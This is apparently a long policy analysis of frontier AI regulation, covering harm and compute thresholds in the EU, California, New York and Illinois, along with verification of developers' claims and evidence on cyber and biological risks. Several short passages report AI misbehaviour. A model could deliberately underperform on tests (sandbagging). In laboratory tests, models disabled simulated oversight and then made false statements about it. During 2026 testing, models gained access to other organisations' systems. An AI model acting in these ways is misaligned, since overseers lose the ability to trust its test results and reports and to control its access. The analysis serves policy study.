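The engrossed bill in the equity row is an earlier version of the Illinois act. New York's penalties are a tenth of what its legislators first approved, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois audit a significant new obligation with no counterpart in California or New York. California's legislators considered requiring audits from 2030 but removed the requirement before passing SB 53.

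A shared definition lets a company prepare one assessment for three states. But any gap in the definition then exists in all three, and nobody will learn from experience whether New York's first definition would have worked better.

California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but this review does not cover the harm thresholds. Officials in New York and Illinois must include any recommended updates to any part of the law in their regular reports, so they could suggest a different number of people or amount of damage. None of the three definitions adjusts the $1 billion for inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years would buy what about $744 million buys now, so the financial threshold would become easier to meet.

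### Three cases

Suppose a man releases a toxic gas in an underground station and seriously injures 60 people. A frontier model gave him expert-level help in making the gas, and he could not have found that help elsewhere. The attack qualifies because 60 is above the current threshold, but 60 would have been too few under the July draft of SB 53 or New York's first text. If 12 of the 60 had only minor injuries, the count would fall to 48 and the attack would no longer qualify. If he had used the model to plan a shooting, the attack would not qualify regardless of the number of victims, because help with ordinary weapons is not a listed route.

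In the next case, a criminal group uses a model to impersonate bank staff and takes $20,000 from each of 60,000 people over a year. The loss is $1.2 billion, which passes the financial threshold if stolen money counts as property. The fraud may still fall outside the definition for two reasons. A court might not regard 60,000 thefts on different days as a single incident. Theft by false pretence is a listed crime, but the model must commit it without meaningful human oversight, and here the criminals choose the victims, check the conversations and move the money.

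The outcome of the fraud case therefore depends on human oversight, whatever "single incident" means. If an agent ran the whole fraud unsupervised, the outcome would depend on the meaning of "single incident". The July draft would have made that question easier to resolve, because a year-long fraud is plainly a "scheme, or course of conduct". Even then, a fraud against exactly 50,000 people would not have counted, because their losses would total exactly $1 billion and the threshold is *more than* $1 billion.

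In the last case, people use models over five years to produce false articles and videos, until millions of citizens no longer believe any news report or election result. The definition does not cover this kind of harm, however severe it becomes, because lost trust is not a death, a serious injury or damage to property.

Suppose a crowd that believed a false election result attacked a counting centre and seriously injured 60 people. The incident would have enough victims to meet the threshold, but the definition does not list persuasion as a route to harm. The Assembly committee warned in its September analysis that large-scale AI persuasion could undermine democratic institutions, and it also described effects on employment and inequality, but none of these harms were included in the definition.

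### What a number can and cannot do

A numerical threshold gives companies and officials a shared sense of scale. Without one, one developer might treat five deaths as catastrophic while another considered only human extinction, and their published frameworks would be hard to compare. The threshold and the list of routes to harm also narrow what developers must assess, which should let them assess each risk in more depth, as the short list in the EU's Code of Practice does. They probably also made the law easier to pass after the veto of SB 1047.

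Hospitals can count the injured after an incident, but a developer has to assess the risk before releasing the model. Testers can find out whether the model helps a novice complete the steps of making a toxic gas, but not whether an attacker would injure 45 people or 60, since that depends on the ventilation, the time of day and how quickly ambulances arrive.

Developers will probably treat any serious ability on one of the listed routes as a possible catastrophic risk and make little use of the exact damage figures. This is a sensible way to follow the law, and it means that what developers study will depend more on the listed routes and the single-incident requirement than on the figures.

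Those two conditions cause the worst omissions. If a model's faults caused two deaths in each of 1,000 separate incidents, 2,000 people would die without any incident approaching the threshold, while one incident with 51 deaths could qualify. Critics could reasonably object that the families of the 2,000 would not find this less catastrophic. A defender could answer that product safety and negligence law already deal with repeated smaller harms, and that SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place. But those laws usually apply after someone has been hurt, while a frontier law is meant to make developers look for danger earlier.

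Legislators could fix part of this while keeping the numerical thresholds. Restoring "scheme, or course of conduct" would let courts add up the losses from a connected series of thefts. Restoring the July wording on cyberattacks would cover models that assist human hackers. Neither change would cover the loss of public trust, which needs a separate rule because it can't be measured in casualties or dollars.

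The EU avoided choosing a figure by requiring a "significant impact" on its market. A regulator there could consider all 60,000 fraud victims together, although the developer might argue that weaker models enable the same fraud. For the gas attack, companies that signed the Code of Practice must assess chemical weapons risks, but they need not first estimate how many people one attack would injure. The Code's category of harmful manipulation could also cover a deliberate campaign to change a large population's beliefs, though perhaps not a gradual, unplanned loss of trust. A company that did not sign the Code has only the general definition to apply, and it could argue that an attack that injures 60 people in one city does not significantly affect a market of about 450 million people.

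## How regulators decide which models are covered

Lawmakers who want developers to study dangerous models before release have to decide which models to cover before anyone has tested them. So they use a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and tends to rise with the danger. The EU, California and South Korea all chose training compute. It picks out models that deserve a closer look fairly well, but it misses some dangerous models and covers more and more ordinary ones as computing gets cheaper.

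### Why laws use training compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which models to cover. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. The measure also spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive. At an optimistic 2024 rental price, they estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

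Training compute relates to risk in three steps. More compute generally lowers a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Models with lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks. More capable models can do more damage when someone misuses them or when they fail. None of these links is exact, and the last is the weakest, because risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well society can cope. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

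Some researchers conclude that a compute threshold should only be an initial filter. Crossing it should trigger notification, testing and perhaps some temporary precautions, and the test results should determine which safeguards a developer needs. Similarly, an airport metal detector cannot distinguish a knife from a belt buckle, but it helps guards decide whom to search. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also recommends using compute to identify models for scrutiny, and warns against using it to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

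Many duties should not depend on compute. A small model can leak personal data or infringe copyright, and an employer can discriminate with a very simple one. Heim and Koessler would cover such harms through rules for all general-purpose models or for particular uses.

### How to estimate a model's compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the weights and other values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model processes in training. The six is roughly the number of operations needed for each parameter and token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

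Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

PhoGPT, the Vietnamese model in ASEAN's guide, has about 3.7 billion parameters. If its 102 billion words are counted as one token each, and VinAI used the text once, the result is:

6 × (3.7 × 10^9) × (1.02 × 10^11) ≈ 2.3 × 10^21

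The true figure could be higher, since many words contain several tokens and developers sometimes train on a text more than once. But even a figure ten times as large would leave PhoGPT far below every general threshold in the table.

| Rule | Threshold | Effect of exceeding it | Llama 3.1 405B | PhoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines of July 2025 | 10^23 | Usually a general-purpose model, if it can generate text, audio, images or video | Above | Below |
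| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | Above, by 3.8 times | Below, by about 4,400 times |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Frontier model | Below, at 38% | Below, by about 44,000 times |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Safety duties, if the model meets further conditions | Below, at 38% | Below, by about 44,000 times |

The 10^23 figure comes from CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. South Korea's act took effect in January 2026, and its enforcement decree combines a compute threshold with conditions on how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and rights.

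Llama 3.1 405B is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but is not covered by California's frontier law, because its training compute falls between the two thresholds. California's threshold of 10^26 operations, adopted from the 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked, is ten times the EU's. The thresholds differ because regulators had different aims. Heim and Koessler explain that the US set its threshold to cover future models, while the EU chose one that some existing models had already passed.

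In a "mixture of experts" model, only part of the network processes each token, so N in the formula should count only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion at a time needs about as much training compute per token as an ordinary model with 32 billion.

Another way to estimate training compute is to count the chips used and how long they run. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips, and more in practice because chips spend some time waiting for data. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that providers report both estimates so that officials can compare them.

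People also disagree about which operations to count. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page includes initial training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by another model). In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the initial training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute and downstream companies repeat it constantly. A year later, Erben and colleagues reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used about 20% of its R1 model's compute for later training to improve the model's reasoning. They recommend counting all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions, and say they would probably have advised differently a year earlier.

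### The EU's procedure

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so officials do not have to prove them first.

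The provider must then notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The deadline can fall before training ends because companies must allocate computing resources for training in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, which reproduces the Act's explanation.

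Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the main training run begins, developers know with enough certainty whether a model will be covered. They propose that a company file a first notice when it settles its allocation of chips, typically three to four weeks before training, then a fuller report after training and another when the model is final. The first notice cannot include test results because no model exists yet, but it would give officials time to prepare their own evaluation.

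When notifying the European Commission, a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the category. The option to rebut matters because compute can overstate a model's ability. A company might waste 2 × 10^25 operations on poor data and produce a model that performs worse than others trained with far less compute. That company should not have to test for the same dangers as the leading developers.

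Hacker and colleagues interpret Article 51 as limiting the category to models that have high-impact capabilities and also present a systemic risk as the Act defines it. The right of rebuttal supports their reading, since a provider can use it to have a highly capable model removed from the category. Recital 111, however, states that a model with high-impact capabilities "should be considered to present systemic risks". In practice the provider has to make the case that its model does not present such risks, so the disagreement will matter mainly when a provider contests a classification.

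The European Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Heim and Koessler summarise:

- the number of parameters
- the quality and size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
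- capabilities, including benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, presumed to be high with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

A provider must wait at least six months after designation before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The European Commission can amend the criteria and must publish a list of all systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

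*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes designating a model that designs proteins. The start-up EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. The paper argues that ESM3 still has high-impact capabilities because it could help with some stages of creating a biological threat, and that its biological inputs and outputs are relevant under Annex XIII.

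The proposal shows how designation could cover a specialised model like the virus designer discussed earlier. But Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, and ESM3 may not qualify because it works only with proteins. Officials would also have to compare its usefulness in biology with that of leading chatbots, which can explain laboratory methods but design proteins less well.

The revoked US executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. ESM3 exceeds that by ten times. Heim and Koessler doubt that a compute threshold works well for biology, because specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models and depend more on good data. A low threshold could cover many laboratories. Designating models individually is more precise, if officials notice the dangerous model in time.

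### Modified models

Most companies alter an existing model rather than train one from scratch, so regulators need to decide when an altered model counts as new. The EU's July 2025 guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the company significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* reports that an indicator of such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute.

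If a laboratory in Singapore trained Llama 3.1 405B further on 200 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, it would use about 4.9 × 10^23 operations by the same formula, or 1.3% of the computation used to train the original model. That would not normally make the laboratory the provider of a new model. It would need to train on more than 5 trillion additional tokens to pass the one-third threshold.

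For very large models, the criterion can miss large modifications. A third of Llama's training compute is about 1.26 × 10^25 operations, so a company could add 1.2 × 10^25, more than the threshold for a whole systemic-risk model, and still fall below the indicator. A small amount of fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. An official who looked only at the amount of compute would miss some of the most worrying modifications. The underlying test of "significant change" could cover them, but it is much harder to apply than a fraction.

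California has no one-third rule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the 10^26 total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or modifications. If a ten-person company fine-tunes an open-weight model that already exceeds 10^26, its version will exceed the threshold too, but it is unclear whether the company has "trained" a frontier model and become a frontier developer. Most of SB 53's heavy duties would not apply to the company because its revenue is low, but it might still have to publish a transparency report before release.

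### Where compute misleads

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, a prominent critic of compute thresholds, wrote in 2024 that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). She called fixed thresholds shortsighted and expected them to fail. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks how regulators use thresholds, which is mainly to require notification and tests.

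Using a training-compute threshold as a filter works well for models above it, because a company can present evidence that its model is harmless and officials can then relax the safeguards. It works less well for models below the threshold, because the filter gives nobody a reason to examine them. The severity of this problem depends on how easily a developer can build a dangerous model with little training compute.

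Better algorithms make it easier every year to train a capable model without reaching a compute threshold. If developers learned to match Llama 3.1 405B with a quarter of the compute, they would need about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler call this ordinary progress rather than circumvention because nobody would have tried to evade the law, but the gap in coverage is the same in either case.

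Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher", can save much more compute. A start-up could have Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens of worked answers and then train a model with 8 billion parameters on them. Writing the answers would take about two operations per parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10^23 in total, and training the student would take another 4.8 × 10^22. Even with the synthetic data included, the total is less than a tenth of the EU threshold. Such a student will usually be worse than its teacher overall, but it might come close in a narrow field such as finding software flaws.

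Developers can also improve a model's answers by giving it more compute each time somebody uses it. They might let it reason for longer, or have it solve a problem 1,000 times and select the best solution. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that neither the EU's threshold nor the former US one accounts for this. As an illustration, he suggests that with extra compute during use, a model might need only 10^24 training operations to gain an ability that would otherwise require 10^26, but he does not report measuring such a case.

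*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that inference scaling could break the whole strategy of training thresholds. However, an older model eventually stops benefiting from extra compute at inference, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much might waste most of it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the initial training, including better use of tools, can equal a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be equivalent to between 1.9 × 10^26 and 7.6 × 10^26 operations, above California's threshold. Heim and Koessler expected such gains to leave the ranking of models mostly unchanged, since larger models benefit too. That assumption is less safe now, because DeepSeek invested heavily in training after the initial stage a few months later.

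If the legal threshold also counted compute at the time of use, the same model would be below it for a customer who asks for a recipe and above it for one who lets the model work for a week on breaking into a network. The developer could not know the total before release.

Ansari considers how regulators could oversee models during use rather than during training. He rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict use, and finds that 15 already have technical foundations in commercial products. This is encouraging only for models on commercial platforms with cooperative operators. He judges none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and people who fine-tune a model can remove controls built into it. Monitoring individual requests, unlike counting training operations, also intrudes on users' privacy. The ratings are partly subjective, although a second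 rater gave identical ratings to five of seven randomly sampled mechanisms.

CERRE (2025), a think tank on European regulation, objects that setting thresholds by compute alone departs from the AI Act's original approach, which was technology-neutral and based on how people use AI systems. The distillation example supports this objection, because two companies could sell equally capable models but face different duties if one used a training method that needed less compute.

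### More models every year

A fixed threshold also covers more models as companies build larger data centres. Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler, and the computing a dollar buys doubles in a little over two years. A training run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost under $2 million by about 2028, so more companies could afford it.

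Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above several thresholds. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They then divided this training compute between large and small models based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when developers used about 90% of training compute on models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median and, in brackets, the range that contained 90% of the results.

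| Group of models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total so far | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, total so far | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above each fixed threshold grows faster every year, while a threshold tied to the largest model covers about 15 new models a year. The first two rows are cumulative totals and the last counts only new models, so the rows are not directly comparable.

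Kumar and Manning tested their method on data from 2020 to 2023, and the ranges contained every observed value. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because they had used data from the same years to build the forecast. Their estimate of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024 is better evidence, because a separate count found 24. The forecast may be too high for the EU, because some models will never be sold there. It may also be too low, because the database omits obscure models and the calculation ignores modified ones.

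Erben and colleagues want thresholds to identify roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They think the lower figure covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, which would take officials' time away from testing newer ones. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, though, even 10^26 would cover 24 models by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028, so the EU would soon have to raise the threshold again. Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force in September 2026.

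Article 51 requires the European Commission to update the threshold when algorithms or hardware improve, but these improvements can justify opposite changes. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a smaller training run can then produce the same ability. Cheaper hardware lets more companies afford a run of 10^25 operations without making the run more dangerous, which is a reason to raise the threshold if officials cannot supervise them all. Lowering the threshold to keep covering models with a dangerous ability would also give officials more models to supervise.

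Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year and a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and Llama 3.1 405B would no longer exceed it. This keeps the workload steady, but as with GPT-4 under the rolling rule, a model could leave the category without becoming safer.

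### Capability thresholds

A threshold based on what a model can do would cover models that become capable through distillation or better algorithms. A distilled model that could find and exploit serious software flaws would meet the threshold however little compute its training had used. AI companies already use capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for those that could create new ones.

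The companies set these levels, often in vague terms, and they also choose most of the tests and interpret the results. A regulator could write more precise levels but would still have to rely on tests that are hard to carry out well. Heim and Koessler explain that failing a test does not prove that a model lacks an ability, since a small change to the question can produce a much better answer. Companies could also choose tests that their models are likely to fail, and a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

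Tests have to wait for a trained model, so a capability threshold alone would let a company train the most powerful model in the world without telling anyone, and thieves could steal the weights before the tests were finished. Lawmakers also have to decide which developers must run the tests. If every developer had to run expert tests for biological weapons risks, VinAI would have had to hire biologists for PhoGPT, which has almost no chance of reaching the threshold. Requiring the tests only above a compute threshold would again miss distilled models trained with less compute than that.

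Some companies use "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. If a model is trained with 10^25 operations using methods four times as efficient as an older model's, its effective compute relative to the older model is 4 × 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use this measure yet because researchers do not agree on how to measure the efficiency gain. Outsiders would also need to know much about a company's secret methods to check the figure.

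Compute thresholds and capability tests are therefore more useful together. A regulator can use compute to decide which developers must run thorough tests, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need. For models below the threshold, the regulator could run a few inexpensive tests itself after release and designate as covered any that do surprisingly well.

### Reach

Under Annex XIII, regulators also consider how widely businesses and the public use a model. Wide use can make an ordinary fault serious, as with the outdated recruitment model that rejects 200,000 people a year. Regulators would identify that model by its 10,000 business users rather than by its compute.

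The figure of 10,000 registered business users is low compared with the EU's more than 30 million businesses, but it does not measure how many people a model affects. A model that a national tax office, three large banks and a mobile phone company use for customer service has five business users, yet perhaps 20 million people depend on its answers. A translation tool with 10,000 registered freelancers has much less influence.

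Users of open-weight models are even harder to count because people can copy the models from one another without registering with the developer. Meta could therefore not give a complete figure for Llama 3.1 405B. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports that a Joint Research Centre study suggested a framework for measuring and reporting how many people use a model. The European Commission (2025) lists the study as one of six on general-purpose models, including one on identifying high-impact capabilities.

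Even with better methods of counting users, a company cannot know how many people will use its model until after release, so reach is unsuitable as a trigger for safety tests before release. Reach is also a poor measure of misuse risk, because a single attacker can do great damage with a model that few other people use. Heim and Koessler suggest combining reach with compute to identify the most widely used models. That makes sense for harms such as discrimination and false answers, which grow with the number of users.

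### Company size

Revenue is easier to measure than any property of a model, because companies already calculate it for investors and tax authorities. SB 53 applies its $500 million revenue test only to developers that have also passed the compute threshold.

This combination spares small developers the cost of the full framework, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no customers could train one of the world's most capable models and still not count as a large frontier developer. Conversely, VinAI would have met a revenue test that includes affiliates when it released PhoGPT, a tiny model, because it belonged to Vingroup, a conglomerate with several billion dollars in revenue.

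Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argue for regulating the companies at the frontier rather than particular models. They prefer a trigger based on a company's total spending on AI research and development, which would include labs funded by investors. They think this would last longer than a compute threshold because it does not depend on one training method. Regulating companies would also let regulators examine company-wide matters, such as how a company protects its secrets and what its staff do with unreleased models.

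The argument for regulating companies rather than individual models is persuasive for internal risks. The 2026 incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to other organisations' systems during testing, depended on how the companies ran their tests as well as on what the models could do. Regulating companies would also avoid disputes over whether an updated model counts as a new one. But a rule based on company spending would not cover a small start-up with a dangerous distilled model, and ESM3's developer and university laboratories are also unlikely to spend as much as the largest AI companies. Company-based rules therefore need a way to add small developers whose models turn out to be dangerous.

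The table applies the tests to four models. The student is the hypothetical one from the distillation example, and some entries are rough judgements.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | PhoGPT | ESM3 | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | Yes | No | No | No |
| More than 10^26 operations | No | No | No | No |
| Dangerous capability | Depends on the tests | Almost certainly not | Possibly, in biology | Possibly, in a narrow field |
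| At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Hard to count | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Unknown before release |
| Company revenue above $500 million | Yes | Yes, with affiliates | No | No |

The two models that might be dangerous despite their size, ESM3 and the student model, meet neither the compute tests nor the revenue test. Only a capability test or an individual designation would cover them. This is the best argument for keeping the EU's power to designate models, even if officials rarely use it.

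### Who checks the figures

In November 2026, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results, and to use all its powers, including fines and removing models from the market.

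A provider calculates the compute used to train its model, notifies the European Commission and then assesses the resulting risks itself. Outsiders can repeat the calculation for Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published the number of parameters and training tokens, but they can only guess when a developer keeps both secret.

Officials with access to the records could compare a compute estimate based on a model's size and training data with one based on chip use. Suppose a company declares 9 × 10^24 operations, based on 200 billion parameters and 7.5 trillion tokens. According to its data centre's records, 10,000 chips worked on the project for 60 days, each performing an average of 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The total is about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the declared amount and well above the EU threshold. The company would have to explain the difference, which may have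 an innocent cause, such as failed runs that did not contribute to the final model.

Undeclared training runs are harder to find. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, much as banks do for people who open accounts. Regulators could also keep a register of large data centres, protect employees who report violations, and investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Distilled models would cause some false alarms under the last method, but officials may want to know about them anyway.

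The main obstacle is legal. Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act authorises officials to obtain data from cloud companies, which may resist disclosing their customers' activities. Cloud companies cannot help when a developer trains a model in its own data centre, and many data centres are outside the EU. Officials can designate an undeclared model once they become aware of it, but this power does not help them find one.

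Evaluation results are harder to verify than compute because a second team has to repeat the tests with similar access to the model. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators spend an extended period at a company with access to its internal models, documents and staff similar to an employee's. They could see whether the company had left an unfavourable test out of its report, which an outsider who only read the report could not.

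The AI Office has not yet decided how evaluations would work. Its questions for the workshop include how long evaluators should stay, who should judge their qualifications, and when a company may delay or redact their findings. It also asks about rotating evaluators and making them wait before changing jobs, since someone who hopes to work for the company may be reluctant to criticise it. The answers matter most for capability thresholds, because officials can check a compute figure with arithmetic and chip records, but whether they can trust a company's claim that its model cannot help make a weapon depends on the evaluators who tested it.

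## How much evidence makes a risk present rather than future

ASEAN's guide treats a risk as present when it has "well-documented occurrence and mitigations". The EU's AI Act also accepts harm that is "reasonably foreseeable", and California's SB 53 requires a risk that is both "foreseeable" and "material". A risk can pass one of these tests and fail another, so governments with the same evidence may disagree about whether to act. The evidence has changed a great deal since January 2025, when the ASEAN guide reported a "broad consensus" that AI could not yet escape human control.

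### Three standards of proof

Documented occurrence is the strictest of the three standards because it requires the harm to have already happened. It protects companies from rules based on speculation, and it works well for frequent harms such as fraud but badly for rare disasters. If an AI-assisted attack on a power grid had a 2% chance of happening each year, there would be an 82% chance of no attack in ten years. An official who waited for a documented case would probably treat the risk as a future one for that whole decade.

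ASEAN's guide also doesn't specify what must occur for a risk to count as present. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers and staff stop it before it does any damage, the guide doesn't explain whether the intrusion alone makes the risk present.

Reasonable foreseeability depends on a credible account of how the harm would happen. Tests, expert judgement and smaller accidents can support it. The AI Act sets no minimum probability, so regulators can act before anyone is hurt, but experts can also argue indefinitely about what is "reasonable".

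SB 53 also limits the risks it covers by size, through the word "material" and through casualty and damage thresholds. The law expects developers to look ahead when they assess risks, but in the text that AGORA reproduces, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident they must report require harm that has already happened.

California's legislators found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk "in the future", and that the state may need more legislation "at that time". They did not specify what evidence would show that the risk had become present.

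AI help with biological weapons is the clearest example of a risk that fails the ASEAN standard but meets the other two. Nobody has documented an attack that depended on a model's help, but a developer can foresee one and would struggle to call the risk immaterial. Voice-clone fraud meets the ASEAN standard because it happens constantly, but a typical case falls far short of the definition in California's SB 53.

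### The "broad consensus" of January 2025

The consensus that ASEAN reported was only about whether AI could become fully autonomous and independent of human constraint. The guide discusses cyberattacks and biological weapons in a separate paragraph and does not report a consensus about them.

On the narrow question of loss of control, the ASEAN guide's claim was accurate when the guide appeared. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which the ASEAN drafters used, reported "broad agreement" among experts that known systems posed no significant risk of loss of control. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) came out in the same month as the guide and described loss of control as a hypothetical future scenario. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes a sentence from the full report that is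 almost identical to ASEAN's.

The phrase "current technology" is the weakness, because a guide that officials consult for years will end up describing outdated technology. Bengio and colleagues reached the same conclusion in February 2026, but they used evidence published before December 2025. They also reported that models in laboratory tests had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) quotes Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, as saying that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Experts could therefore still agree that AI was controllable even as the evidence for that view weakened.

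### Cyber offence

AI-assisted hacking met ASEAN's standard of documented occurrence within about a year. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It was less clear whether a model could carry out a long attack without human help.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well advanced models can attack simulated computer networks, called network ranges. One range represents a company's network, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mythos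 Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can complete the attack but not to measure how reliably it does so. The result is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A real company might have noticed the intruder at the fifth step and disconnected the affected computers. But many small companies have nobody watching their networks at night, so the simulation may be fairly realistic for them.

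In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework for cybersecurity. A company has little reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges it to restrict its product, although a reputation for powerful models can attract customers and investors. The designation describes what the model could do without safeguards, and is not evidence that anyone has used the model to attack a hospital or power grid.

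The November open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, also claims that 2026 brought a "seismic shift" in systemic risk as the latest models, led by Mythos, acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities. The test results support the claim about capabilities. How much the risk of mass harm rose depends partly on defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

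### Biological weapons

The best public evidence on biology comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 used the internet without AI, and the other 77 used the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

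Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received no protocols or technical instruction. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI | P value |
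|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The first is so small that two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it. The second suggests AI may have helped with one task, and participants with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

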